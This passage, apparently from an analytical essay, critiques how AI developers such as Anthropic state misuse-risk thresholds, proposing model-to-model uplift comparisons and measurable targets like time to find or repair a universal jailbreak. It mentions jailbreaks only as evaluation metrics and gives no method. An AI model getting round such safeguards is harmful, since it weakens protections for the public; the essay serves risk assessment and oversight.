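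But "significant obstacles" is a very easy standard to meet. Almost any classifier is a significant obstacle compared with 2023, when jailbreaks were freely available, and Anthropic didn't say which test result would have made it delay Opus 4. Verbal risk ratings are similarly vague. Mowshowitz, discussing the August report's section on misaligned models, objects that no strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium" risk. When Anthropic changed its label for the February risk, readers therefore couldn't tell how much worse it thought the risk was.

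Developers can avoid some of the guesswork by comparing models. The number of attempts and the damage per success multiply every risk in the calculation, so they cancel out when a developer divides one model's uplift by another's. The example developer similarly aims to make its guarded model no riskier than a less capable model without safeguards. Suppose the bread company had accepted last year's unguarded model, which added 0.15 loaves a year by the same calculation. The new guarded model adds 0.13, so it passes, and it would still pass if there were 1,000 bakers instead of ten. The comparison fails if the stronger model attracts more attackers or helps them do more damage, or if the company was wrong to accept the older model.

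This seems a better use of the calculation than announcing an expected number of deaths. A developer could also set limits on things it can observe directly, such as the hours a skilled team needs to find a universal jailbreak or the days it takes to repair one. Anthropic's forecast of one day in five to ten was the easiest part of its 2025 argument for it to check against events. It set no comparable public target for repair time, so when it reported that repairs had taken longer than it hoped, outsiders couldn't tell whether the delay was a few days or several months.
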